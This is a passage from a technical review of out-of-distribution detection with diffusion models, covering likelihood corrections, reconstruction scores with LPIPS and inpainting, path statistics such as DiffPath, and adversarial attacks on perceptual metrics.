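Cascaded models normally give no usable likelihood for the image itself, because they assign a joint probability to several overlapping copies of it at different resolutions. The solution is to split the image with a transform that preserves volume. A wavelet transform, for example, turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 768 coarse values and 2,304 detail values. The log-likelihood of the image is then the log-likelihood of the coarse values plus that of the detail values given the coarse values.

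The wavelet version fits CIFAR-10 at 2.35 bits per dimension, compared with 2.49 for a standard variational diffusion model, which learns its noise schedule during training. With the typicality test, the wavelet version reached an AUROC of 0.74 against SVHN, and a version that uses the Laplacian pyramid instead reached 0.71. The standard model is listed at 0.53. Against constant images, both cascaded models scored 1.0, while Glow and PixelCNN++ scored 0.0. Constant images have extremely high likelihoods, which a two-sided test flags as abnormal.

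A short calculation shows why the test does less well on SVHN. Suppose the log-likelihoods of normal images and outliers both follow bell curves of the same width. Measure them from the normal average, and call a random normal image's value I and a random outlier's value O. The test ranks the pair correctly when |O| > |I|, which is the same as

(O − I) · (O + I) > 0

With equal widths, the two factors are independent and have the same distribution. Let p be the probability that the outlier has the higher likelihood, so that plain likelihood has an AUROC of 1 − p. Each factor is positive with probability p, and the product is positive when both factors have the same sign, so

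AUROC of the typicality test = p² + (1 − p)²

For the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN, so p = 0.895. The formula then predicts an AUROC of 0.81 for the typicality test, close to the 0.790 they measured, so even a strong reversal yields only a decent detector. The test can't help when likelihood carries no signal, since p = 0.5 gives 0.5.

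By the same formula, a diffusion model with the usual reversal and an AUROC near 0.09 should reach about 0.83 with the typicality test. The standard model's 0.53 is far below that, which may be because its likelihoods had a different spread or because the baseline was weak. Either way, the gain from 0.53 to 0.74 is poor evidence that cascading helped, especially as the flow-matching model did better without it.

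### When low density is the right thing to look for

There is a theoretical case for likelihood, and it says precisely which outliers likelihood is good for. The argument goes back to Bishop in the 1990s, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends it to AUROC. Let p_in be the density of normal images and p_out that of outliers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test catches more outliers at a given false alarm rate than one that thresholds the ratio

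r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Since this holds at every false alarm rate, r also has the best possible AUROC. If outliers are uniformly distributed, p_out is constant and r(x) is proportional to 1/p_in(x). Ranking images by low density is then the same as ranking them by r, so no other score can beat likelihood.

Among pixel images, though, a uniform draw looks like television static. Likelihood detects static very well, and Glow, PixelCNN++ and the diffusion models in the cascaded comparison all scored 1.0 on it. House numbers, by contrast, are concentrated in a small region of smooth images where p_out is very large, which a detector that treats p_out as constant ignores.

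The CCLR subtracts a background term from the log-likelihood, which amounts to a guess at p_out in this ratio. The guess is that outliers resemble whatever is easy to predict at low noise levels. That is reasonable when the outliers are SVHN images and the normal images are from CIFAR-10, but it may be wrong when the outliers are busy and the normal images are simple.

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates used to measure density. Suppose 80% of normal data lies evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, and 20% between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first interval is stretched to ten times its length, the densities become 0.08 and 0.2, so the interval that looked more normal now looks less normal, even though it still holds 80% of the data. A detector could therefore keep the likelihood and look for coordinates in which the outliers are spread more evenly.

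### Likelihood in the feature space of an encoder

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, as an encoder that turns each image into 512 numbers, called features, which describe its content. A variational diffusion model learns the density of the normal images' features, and the probability flow ODE gives each test image's log-likelihood. A second score uses only the density at the noise end of the path and leaves out the volume term.

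The evaluation uses OpenOOD, a common benchmark with fixed datasets and encoders. The table compares these scores on CIFAR-10 with Heng and colleagues' pixel-space result and with a simple alternative that measures distance to the nearest training features.

| Score (CIFAR-10 as normal data) | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative ELBO on pixels | 0.091 | 0.521 |
| Log-likelihood of features | 0.933 | 0.865 |
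| Density at the noise end, features | 0.939 | 0.885 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, features | 0.927 | 0.897 |

The SVHN failure is gone, and even CIFAR-100, on which the pixel model did about as well as chance, is mostly detectable. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, also found that a diffusion model of CIFAR-10 pixels assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, while a model of ResNet-18 features did not.

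It is less clear how much the likelihood itself contributes, because the nearest-neighbour method does about as well on the same features. Ding and colleagues tested this more widely, using three encoders trained without labels, the thousand-category ImageNet-1K as normal data and four collections of outliers. The average AUROC of the diffusion likelihood was 0.932 with the encoder DINOv2, 0.872 with DINO and 0.638 with MAE. For any one encoder, the likelihood and the two competing methods were within 0.03 of each other. With MAE features, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.414 against iNaturalist, a mild form of the familiar reversal in which outliers score as more likely than normal images.

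Their experiment with tissue slides gave a similar result. The normal images showed healthy tissue and the outliers contained tumours. The likelihood reached 0.894 with Uni, an encoder trained on tissue slides, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

The likelihood did outperform other label-free methods with one encoder, a vision transformer trained to classify images. With no labels for the density model, Ding and colleagues reached an average of 0.952, compared with 0.929 for the best label-free rival. Conditioning the diffusion model on the class predicted by the classifier raised this to 0.964, about level with the best method that uses labels (0.962). Training took only about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which then scored 1,500 images per second once their features were available.

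The OpenOOD results were much worse on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes. The feature likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.522 against outliers similar to the normal images and 0.638 against more distant ones. A plain Gaussian that treats every feature as independent scored 0.709 and 0.772. The suggested reason is that the diffusion model was too small or trained too briefly to capture all 200 classes. This may be right, since Ding and colleagues found that, on DINOv2 features, models that fit the normal data better also detected outliers better. But the Gaussian mixture described earlier became a better detector as its fit got worse, so a better density model would not necessarily improve detection.

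Using a pretrained encoder also changes the task. A ResNet-18 classifier is trained on class labels, which the unsupervised setting rules out. Encoders such as DINOv2 need no labels, but they are trained on a very large outside collection that may well include images like the outliers. The SVHN failure disappears partly because the encoder adds information that a density model trained only on normal pixels lacks about which differences between images matter.

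### Why no score works for all outliers

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the SVHN failure to estimation error in their 2021 paper. They also argue, more generally, that no score can guarantee better detection than chance without some assumption about which outliers matter.

For example, suppose there are four kinds of image, and a detector gives A and B a score of 1 and C and D a score of 2. The probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for normal images, and 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 for outliers. In both groups, half of the images score 1 and half score 2, so the AUROC is 0.5 even though the two distributions are clearly different. The same method works against any score that gives different kinds of image the same value, because outliers can match the share of normal images at each score while containing a different mix of kinds.

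The construction works even against the true likelihood, so a perfect estimate of the normal density would not help. It doesn't contradict the optimality argument, because that argument assumes uniform outliers and the construction's outliers are not uniform. But it means that no corrected likelihood can be correct for all outliers. The CCLR, the typicality test and the choice of encoder each favour some outliers over others.

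The objection has limited practical force. The outliers in the example are built to defeat one particular score, and nobody expects a hospital's stray images to match its X-rays so exactly in likelihood. Still, the objection means that success on a few pairs of datasets does not establish that a correction works for outliers in general, so its proponents have to specify which outliers it is meant to detect.

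### Joint likelihood of an input and a prediction

One way to answer is to care only about the inputs on which some other model makes mistakes. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, do this for models that predict physical quantities, such as the later state of a fluid flow from its present state. They train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs x and correct outputs y. For a new input, the prediction model supplies an output y_pred, and the score is the joint log-likelihood

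log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x)

The first term is the ordinary likelihood of the input. The second is low when the prediction doesn't fit the input, even if the input looks familiar. A new case raises an alarm if its score falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of 32 training samples.

A heuristic argument supports the idea. If the prediction model's average error is small, error times density must be small for nearly all draws from the training source, so a high density implies a low error. But outliers are not drawn from the training source, so the argument gives no guarantee for the cases that matter most, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

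On the hardest task, a mixture of fluid-flow datasets, the joint likelihood had an AUROC of 0.992 for detecting large prediction errors. With a threshold, it classified 94.7% of cases correctly, compared with 40.4% for the likelihood of the input alone. The average AUROC across five scientific tasks was 0.945, and the lowest was 0.808, for outlining brain tumours in scans.

The comparison between joint and input likelihood counts against input likelihood less than it seems to. NS-Sines, the dataset with the highest input likelihoods and large prediction errors, was part of the training data. Its images are therefore in-distribution in the usual sense and should have high input likelihoods. The errors were large because the prediction model hadn't learned to handle these images. Joint likelihood is better for identifying bad predictions, but that is a different task from detecting unfamiliar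 images.

Raonić and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They gave the diffusion model a fourth image channel filled with the class label. When they filled this channel with the classifier's most probable label at test time, the SVHN failure came back, with SVHN images generally having higher joint likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The label channel did not remove the advantage smooth images have in log p(x).

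Raonić and colleagues then filled each pixel of the channel with a label drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities. A confident classifier gives a nearly constant channel, as in training, while an unsure one gives a speckled channel, to which the diffusion model assigns a low likelihood. In effect, this adds a penalty for low confidence. SVHN images no longer had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, but the likelihoods of the two datasets clearly overlapped. The separation improved once they kept only the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got right with at least 90% confidence. But they filtered only the CIFAR-10 images, and the filter needs the correct labels, which a detector in use doesn't have. They conclude that separating the two datasets further would require reducing the influence of background pixels on the likelihood.

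## The case for restoring the image from partial noise

A reconstruction detector measures the distance between an image and its restoration, without computing a density. A network trained only on photographs should restore a noisy photograph well, but it should turn a noisy house number into something more like a photograph. If the SVHN failure comes from the very high densities that models assign to smooth images, a detector that doesn't use density might avoid it.

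Autoencoders ignore density too, yet they fail badly on this pair. When Graham and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and scored images by squared pixel error, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.032, even lower than Glow's 0.061. A narrower bottleneck gave 0.027. Autoencoders with an added memory of typical codes scored between 0.042 and 0.331, depending on their size. A proposed explanation is that a network able to reproduce complicated images reproduces simpler ones with even less error. Any improvement therefore has to come from how a diffusion model repairs images or how the detector measures distance.

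### Choosing the bottleneck at test time

Noise is the bottleneck in a diffusion model, so whoever runs the detector can choose at test time how much of the image's information gets through. At the highest noise levels, none of the original image is left and the model generates a new one. With a model trained on SVHN, Graham and colleagues found that restored house numbers still resembled the originals up to about t = 500 or 600 out of 1,000. Outliers began to look different after t = 100 and had lost almost all resemblance by t = 400.

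AnoDDPM, which Wyatt and colleagues published in 2022, restores images from a single noise level that users tune to each dataset. It looks for local anomalies within an image and adds simplex noise, a smooth random pattern that resembles clouds, instead of independent noise at each pixel. Graham and colleagues adapted the method to whole images. They switched to Gaussian noise because simplex noise made detection worse, and used the squared pixel error after restoring from t = 250 as the score.

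For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this gave an AUROC of 0.378. Restoring from t = 500 raised it to 0.510, about chance, but lowered the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST clothing against MNIST digits from 0.918 to 0.815. Someone with only normal images cannot tell which noise level will suit the outliers they later encounter.

### A hundred restorations and two distances

Graham and colleagues' solution is to use the whole range of noise levels. They noise the image to 100 evenly spaced levels and restore it from each. A sampler that visits every level on the way down would need 50,500 network calls, so they use a faster one, PLMS, which covers the 1,000 levels in 100 steps. Restoring from the lowest level then takes one call, from the next level two, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 calls per image.

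They compare each restoration with the original by squared pixel error and by LPIPS. The LPIPS distance, as Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues describe it in *R-LPIPS* (2023), is

d(x, x̂) = Σ_j (1/(H_j W_j)) · Σ_(h,w) ‖w_j ⊙ (φ_j(x) − φ_j(x̂))‖²

where φ_j is the output of layer j of a classification network at position (h, w), H_j and W_j are that layer's height and width, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. The network is usually AlexNet, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The weights w_j come from a second round of training on human judgements of which images look alike.

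Measuring two distances at 100 noise levels gives 200 numbers, and their scales differ greatly because heavy noise changes every image more than faint noise does. The detector therefore converts each number to a Z-score, which is how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for held-out normal images. Suppose normal images have an average LPIPS of 0.02 at a low noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.40 at a high level, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An image that scores 0.03 and 0.45 gets Z-scores of 2 and 0.5, so the difference of 0.01 at the low level is more unusual than the difference of 0.05 at the high level. The OOD score is the unweighted average of all 200 Z-scores.

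This average worked better than fitting a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the 200 numbers. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, for example, the average scored 0.685, the Gaussian mixture 0.558 and the support vector machine 0.568.

The diffusion detector reached an AUROC of 0.979 at telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images. A method that doesn't restore images, and instead fits a density to several statistics from Glow, scored 0.964. But the diffusion detector did better than that method on 13 of 15 dataset pairs, and some of the largest gains were on images turned upside down. On upside-down Fashion-MNIST clothing, it scored 0.886, compared with 0.671 for the Glow-based method.

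A separate test used six kinds of medical image, such as chest X-rays and head scans, with each kind in turn serving as the normal data. The lowest AUROC was 0.993.

### What each distance contributes

The ablation in the same paper separates the two distances. The table sets it beside Glow's likelihood and the single-level detector.

| Normal images / outliers | Glow likelihood | One level, pixels | 100 levels, pixels | 100 levels, LPIPS | 100 levels, both |
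|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.061 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.523 | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.059 | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.085 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

With pixel error alone, using a hundred noise levels is hardly better than using one for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The AUROC is 0.402, so the ranking is still reversed and the detector is of no use. The reversal is milder than for the diffusion ELBO, which scored 0.091. Replacing pixel error with LPIPS raises the AUROC to 0.985 without changing the diffusion model or its restorations.

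Reducing the number of levels leads to the same conclusion. With both distances but only two levels, which takes 66 network calls, the AUROC for this pair is still 0.918. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC falls to 0.390, so the range of levels matters there.

The Gaussian-pixel example suggests why extra network calls do not rescue the pixel error. Normal pixels there have variance s², the test image has pixel variance v, and the noised pixel is y = x + n · ε. Suppose the detector restores the image by following the probability flow ODE all the way back, instead of in one step. For Gaussian data this simply shrinks y:

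x̂ = c · y, with c = s / √(s² + n²)

The restoration error on a pixel is then (c − 1) · x + c · n · ε, and its expected square is

E(x̂ − x)² = (1 − c)² · v + c² · n²

For the textured training source from before, with s² = 0.09, and noise with n² = 1, so that ᾱ(t) = 0.5, a textured normal image has an expected error of 0.128 and a nearly flat outlier with v = 0.0025 has 0.084. The outlier's error is lower, as it was with one-step denoising. The coefficient of v is positive at every noise level, so the outlier's error is still lower after averaging over levels. A sampler that draws fresh noise at each step gives a different formula, but its error also grows with v.

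### Where pixel restoration does help

On some dataset pairs, the pixel error uses the structure in real images well and scores much higher than Glow's likelihood. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the pixel error scores 0.924 and Glow's likelihood scores 0.085. For CelebA against SVHN, the scores are 0.775 and 0.059.

Upside-down faces are even better evidence because they have the same pixel values and texture as upright ones, so the outliers are exactly as simple as the normal images. The pixel error over 100 levels still scores 0.865 on this test, compared with 0.579 for Glow's likelihood and 0.532 for the autoencoder. The diffusion model has evidently learned where the parts of a face belong.

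Pixel restoration helps with faces and clothing but not with CIFAR-10, possibly because the images in a face or clothing dataset share a layout, while CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles do not. Goodier and Campbell's loss curves fit this explanation, since they crossed for Fashion-MNIST but not for CIFAR-10.

Pixel restoration also seems to work well on medical images. At 64 × 64, the single-level pixel detector scored between 0.877 and 0.990 on the six kinds of image. A hospital with similar data might not need LPIPS.

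### The reply that the distances are complementary

Graham and colleagues observe that pixel error and LPIPS each fail on some dataset pairs, and that combining them is nearly always better than using either alone. They do not present LPIPS as the better distance. The result for CIFAR-10 against CelebA supports them, because pixel error scores 0.703 there while LPIPS is at chance.

Across all 15 pairs, the average AUROC is 0.717 for pixel distance, 0.748 for LPIPS and 0.795 for the two combined. The combination beats both single distances on nine pairs, equals the better one on two, and trails it by at most 0.018 on the other four. This is a good reason to use both distances when it isn't known which outliers to expect.

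Restoring the image from partial noise does not solve the SVHN failure, however. On that pair of datasets, pixel error slightly favours the wrong ranking, and the correct ranking comes from a network trained on a large set of labelled photographs of other things. Relying on this network means the method is not fully unsupervised, and the same is true of the encoders used for feature likelihoods.

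### Inpainting part of the image

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, damage the image differently, by dividing it into an 8 × 8 grid and erasing every other patch in a checkerboard pattern. For a 32 × 32 image, each patch is 4 × 4 pixels. The diffusion model then fills the gaps, a process called inpainting.

The gaps start as pure noise. At each denoising step, the model makes the whole picture slightly less noisy, and the algorithm then overwrites the patches outside the gaps with the original image, noised to the same level. This leads the model to fill the gaps to match their surroundings. The next attempt swaps the erased and kept patches, so two attempts cover the whole image. The OOD score is the median LPIPS distance between the original and the results of ten attempts. Using the median limits the effect of an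 unusually poor result.

Inpainting achieved an average AUROC of 0.907 over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 0.581 for the likelihood of the same kind of diffusion model. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, inpainting scored 0.992 and the likelihood scored 0.180. The likelihood did better when the two datasets were swapped, scoring 0.974 compared with 0.914 for inpainting. Detecting CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 as the normal data remained difficult, and inpainting scored 0.607.

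Liu and colleagues then kept the inpainted images and changed the distance measure. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local structure using a fixed formula rather than a trained network. SimCLRv2 is a network trained on unlabeled images, and the distance is the angle between its features for the two images.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | KMNIST / MNIST |
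|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 0.155 | 0.548 | 0.835 |
| SSIM | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.922 |
| LPIPS | 0.992 | 0.607 | 0.978 |
| SimCLRv2 features | 0.970 | 0.713 | 0.920 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the two distances based on a pretrained network work, while the other two rank the datasets in the wrong order. SSIM already allows for differences in contrast, so if LPIPS succeeded only because it weighs errors against an image's own contrast, SSIM should have scored much higher than 0.329. The SimCLRv2 result shows that class labels are not essential.

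How the image is damaged matters much less. Replacing the checkerboard with noise at t = 500 and ordinary denoising gave 0.976 with LPIPS. Erasing a single square in the middle gave 0.978.

Results on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, are further evidence that restoration itself can improve detection. Against MNIST digits, inpainting scored 0.835 with plain pixel error, while the diffusion likelihood scored 0.152 and an autoencoder's pixel error scored 0.102.

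Comparison with a baseline that uses no diffusion model gives an estimate of what inpainting adds to the pretrained features. The baseline measures how far an image's SimCLRv2 features lie from those of the training images, allowing for the spread of each feature. It scored 0.888 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and inpainting with the same features added 0.082, so most of the detection performance on this pair came from the pretrained network. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the baseline scored 0.806 and inpainting reduced that to 0.713.

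Noise can also be added to pretrained features, at one or several layers, so that a diffusion model restores the features instead of pixels. The one-step identity applies to any vector, so the squared restoration error from a single model call is one rescaled term of the ELBO for the features. This score should have the same strengths as feature likelihoods and the same dependence on the encoder.

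### Satellite images and restoration along the ODE

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, test restoration on satellite images of Germany and Louisiana taken before and after floods. They train only on the pre-flood images. Their first method is one-step denoising, averaged over several noise draws. Their second, ODEED, follows the probability flow ODE from the image part of the way towards noise and back, without adding random noise, then measures the difference between the original and restored images.

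The deterministic method uses an ODE that can run in either direction, so an exact solver would return every image unchanged, including outliers. The score is therefore the solver's own error over a limited number of steps (20 in most cases), which is larger where the path bends sharply. This makes it more like a measurement of the path than the reconstruction error from a bottleneck.

| Normal images / outliers | One step, pixels | One step, LPIPS | ODE, pixels | ODE, LPIPS |
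|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, before / after flood | 0.288 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.879 |
| Louisiana, before / after flood | 0.422 | 0.909 | 0.690 | 0.945 |
| Germany, no visible flood / flood | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.836 | 0.753 |
| Louisiana, no visible flood / flood | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.641 |
| Germany / Louisiana | 0.863 | 0.796 | 0.412 | 0.543 |
| Louisiana / Germany | 0.335 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.683 |

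The one-step pixel error is consistent with the identity. It detects images of Louisiana as outliers when images of Germany are the normal data, but it reverses the ranking when Louisiana is normal, just as likelihoods do with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Using LPIPS instead of pixel error corrects the ranking in that case and in both comparisons of images from before and after the floods. The deterministic method does best when the outliers show floods, but it does poorly when they show another region, and one-step denoising with LPIPS is better in that case.

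Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that LPIPS suits changes to the whole scene, such as different light or season, while pixel error suits local changes such as a flooded street. That would explain why ODEED does better with pixel error in the two flood rows. The flood test for Germany may be small, since nearly all the error rates reported for it are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 pictures showed a flood.

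The noise level also makes a large difference, and the best one depends on both the task and the distance. It is tuned on a held-out validation set. If that set has to contain outliers, the method needs outliers to choose the noise level, which restoring from a hundred levels was meant to avoid.

They also swapped the two diffusion models. On images of Louisiana before and after the flood, the deterministic method with LPIPS scored 0.945 with the model trained on Louisiana and 0.946 with the one trained on Germany, so the score hardly depended on the training region in this test. They see this result as promising for conditions that change over time. For visible floods in Germany, however, the swap lowered the score from 0.753 to 0.458.

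Average brightness alone detected cloudy pictures better than one-step restoration with a model trained on clear ones. Brightness scored 0.883, while restoration scored 0.851 with pixel error and 0.843 with LPIPS.

### A "likelihood-free" score in reinforcement learning

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses restoration outside image analysis, in offline reinforcement learning. There, a program learns to control something, such as a simulated robot, from a fixed record of past states, actions and rewards. The program tends to overrate actions missing from the record, because no data corrects its estimates. A detector for unfamiliar actions can signal when the program should be cautious.

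They train one diffusion model on the recorded actions, given the state, and another on the states. To check an action a, they add noise of a randomly chosen strength σ, restore the action with one network call, and compute the length of the difference:

score = ‖a − â‖, where â is the restoration of a + σ · ε

An action counts as OOD if its score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores in the record. For each OOD action, the program predicts the resulting state. The action gets a bonus if that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one the best familiar action would reach, and a penalty otherwise.

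Wang and colleagues call the score a "likelihood-free surrogate" and argue that it is more reliable than likelihood, citing the failures of Glow and variational autoencoders. The one-step identity contradicts the claim that the score is likelihood-free. At a given noise strength and draw, the squared score is σ² times the squared noise-prediction error. This makes it a rescaled term of the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the action given the state. Taking the square root does not change the ranking. Unlike the full ELBO, the method does not sum over noise levels.

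That doesn't make it a bad detector. A simulated robot's action is typically a short list of joint commands, not thousands of pixels, so differences in entropy can add up much less. Their comparisons of detectors involve ensembles, dropout and a conditional autoencoder. None of these is a likelihood score, so the comparisons provide no evidence that restoration beats likelihood here.

Over nine simulated walking and running tasks, the full method averaged 93.2 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 93.0 for the best rival. A version that penalised every OOD action equally averaged about 91.6. These scores measure how well the robot moves, so they reflect the detector's quality only indirectly.

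### Attacks on LPIPS

A detector that relies on LPIPS has the weaknesses of the network LPIPS uses to compare images. Small perturbations can easily mislead classification networks, and Ghazanfari and colleagues tested whether they can also distort the LPIPS distance. For each image x, they searched for a perturbation δ that maximised the squared difference between the features of x + δ and x without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. The LPIPS distance rose above 0.5 for nearly all the validation images in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. Earlier work had taken 0.5 as the point at which people notice a difference, yet these pairs looked nearly identical.

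A budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is about 13/255, over six times the 2/255 that Cao and colleagues allow in their attacks on detectors. The effect could be much smaller at 2/255.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used a test that does not depend on the scale of the distance. They took 12,227 sets of three images, a reference and two distorted versions, where everyone asked had picked the same version as closer to the reference. They then perturbed that version until the metric ranked it as the more distant one. Every metric they tried was susceptible to common attacks, including PGD. Perturbations that slightly bend the image, computed on LPIPS with AlexNet, also misled other metrics whose weights the attack never used, so keeping the choice of metric secret would give only limited protection.

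Training LPIPS on perturbed images makes it somewhat more resistant to attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained it this way to produce R-LPIPS. On distortions produced by neural networks, ordinary LPIPS scored 83.5% for agreement with human choices, but this fell to 70.0% when an attacker perturbed one of the two versions by up to 8/255. R-LPIPS fell from 83.0% to 75.2%. An attack aimed directly at R-LPIPS left its distances far below a threshold of 0.5, but that threshold came from ordinary LPIPS, and the two scales may not match.

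Both studies increase the distance between images that look alike, which for an OOD detector corresponds to a false alarm. Suppose an attacker perturbs a normal photograph in this way, and the diffusion model, trained only on clean photographs, removes the perturbation during restoration. The detector then compares the perturbed photograph with a clean one, and the attack has increased the distance between those two images. The attacker needs AlexNet's public weights but no gradient through the diffusion model. The attack would work best at noise levels high enough to obscure the perturbation but low enough to preserve the photograph. It should also work on inpainting, which redraws half of the image at each attempt.

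This is an inference, since neither study attacked a detector. Averaging LPIPS with pixel error would offer little protection. If the perturbation raises all 100 LPIPS Z-scores by 6 and leaves the pixel Z-scores unchanged, the overall score still rises by 3 standard deviations of a typical measurement.

Making an outlier look normal is harder, because the attacker has to bring the image and its restoration closer together, and the restoration changes with the perturbation. The gradient has to pass through the restoration, which takes up to 100 successive network calls for a single level. With a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 detector, however, the attacker mainly needs to reduce the LPIPS half of the score, because the pixel errors already tend to be lower than a photograph's. Since two levels are enough for an AUROC of 0.918, a perturbation computed on a few levels might also work against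 all hundred. Neither Graham and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this, as they did not attack their own detectors.

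## The case for measuring the path from image to noise

The probability flow ODE carries an image through every noise level, but a likelihood reduces that path to one number. Some researchers keep more information by taking measurements at several noise levels or along the path, then fitting a second, much smaller density model to these measurements. They hope that images from different sources take different paths even when their likelihoods are misleading.

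### Slope lengths at ten noise levels

The idea is older than most diffusion detectors. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) trained a network to estimate the slope of the log-density at ten noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. Researchers call this slope the score, which is unrelated to an OOD score. The magnitudes of the slope at the ten levels give ten numbers per image. A second model learns which combinations of these numbers are common among normal training images, and the detector flags images with uncommon ones.

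Measuring the slope of log p(x) at a single noise level can miss some outliers. The slope is the gradient of p(x) divided by p(x), so it tends to be long where density is low, but it shrinks to zero at the top of any peak, however small. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with data on a line, where most points lie near 10 and the outliers are a few points around 30 and a small cluster near 50. Points in the small cluster have short slopes, even with added noise of standard deviation 10. Noise of standard deviation 20 gives them long slopes, but at that level the points around 30 overlap with the normal data, so no single level exposes both kinds of outlier.

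With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.955 with a Gaussian mixture as the second model, 0.967 with a normalizing flow, and 0.991 with the distance to the numbers of the nearest training images. The noise levels were the defaults of an existing image generator, so nobody had tuned them to SVHN.

A second experiment used brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 as the normal data. The AUROC was 0.999 for one-year-olds and fell steadily to 0.950 for six-year-olds, whose brains look more like those in the normal data. The younger children came from a different study, so differences between scanners may have made their scans easier to detect, but these differences would not easily explain the steady fall with age.

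### Speed and bending along a deterministic path

DiffPath, the method of Heng and colleagues, follows the path itself and uses one diffusion model for every detection task, even if that model has never seen the normal data. The path comes from DDIM, a deterministic sampler that usually turns noise into images. DiffPath runs it in the other direction. Let y = x_t/√ᾱ(t) be the rescaled image and n = √((1 − ᾱ(t))/ᾱ(t)) the ratio of noise to signal. Each step is then

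y_next = y + (n_next − n) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

If a pixel has y = 0.5, the predicted noise is 0.4 and n rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the pixel moves to 0.58. The noise prediction is therefore the path's rate of change. If the next prediction is 0.7, the path has bent, and the change of 0.3 divided by the time step measures how sharply. DiffPath takes ten such steps and computes two statistics:

speed = √(Σ_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²)

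curvature = √(Σ_t ‖Δε_θ/Δt‖²)

where Δε_θ is the change in the prediction from one step to the next. Heng and colleagues describe the second as only one term of the full derivative, the part due to time alone, and list this as a limitation. But the image also moves between the two predictions, so the difference covers the whole change along the path.

The detector computes a statistic for each normal training image and fits a kernel density estimate to the values, which places a small bell curve on each value and adds the curves together. A test image looks normal if its value has high density. With a model trained on ImageNet, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.856 for speed and 0.965 for curvature, compared with 0.091 for the diffusion likelihood.

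That comparison changes several things at once. The likelihood score was one-sided and came from a model trained on CIFAR-10, while the path statistics came from an ImageNet model and were scored with a two-sided test. A later version of DiffPath scored 0.939 on this pair with a model trained on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet model is not the reason for the gain. The two-sided test probably explains much of the gain. The typicality formula already gave about 0.83 for a two-sided test on such a likelihood, and Heng and colleagues list a typicality test on Glow at 0.870. Curvature scores higher than that, but speed does not.

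The Gaussian-pixel example shows how two-sidedness alone can be enough. For normal pixels with variance s², the exact path is y = x · √(s² + n²)/s, and the noise prediction along it is

ε̂ = n · x / (s · √(s² + n²))

At high noise its average square approaches v/s², where v is the test image's pixel variance. A normal image gives 1. A flat outlier gives 0.03 under the model of textured images, and a textured outlier gives 36 under the model of flat ones, so a two-sided test detects both. But the statistic depends on the image only through v, as the likelihood does, so in this example the path adds no information.

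### Six numbers and twelve dataset pairs

A path's length alone leaves out a lot of information, including sign. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an image and its negative take mirror-image paths with identical speed and curvature, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against its own negatives was 0.500, no better than chance. The six-number version of DiffPath therefore sums the first, second and third powers of the predicted noise over all pixels and steps, and does the same for the noise's rate of change. The odd powers keep the sign, so they can distinguish an image from its negative. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the six numbers gave an AUROC of 0.994 on the negatives.

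The table shows Heng and colleagues' results, including their re-run of the multiscale method, which needs a separate network for each normal dataset. Textures is a collection of surface patterns.

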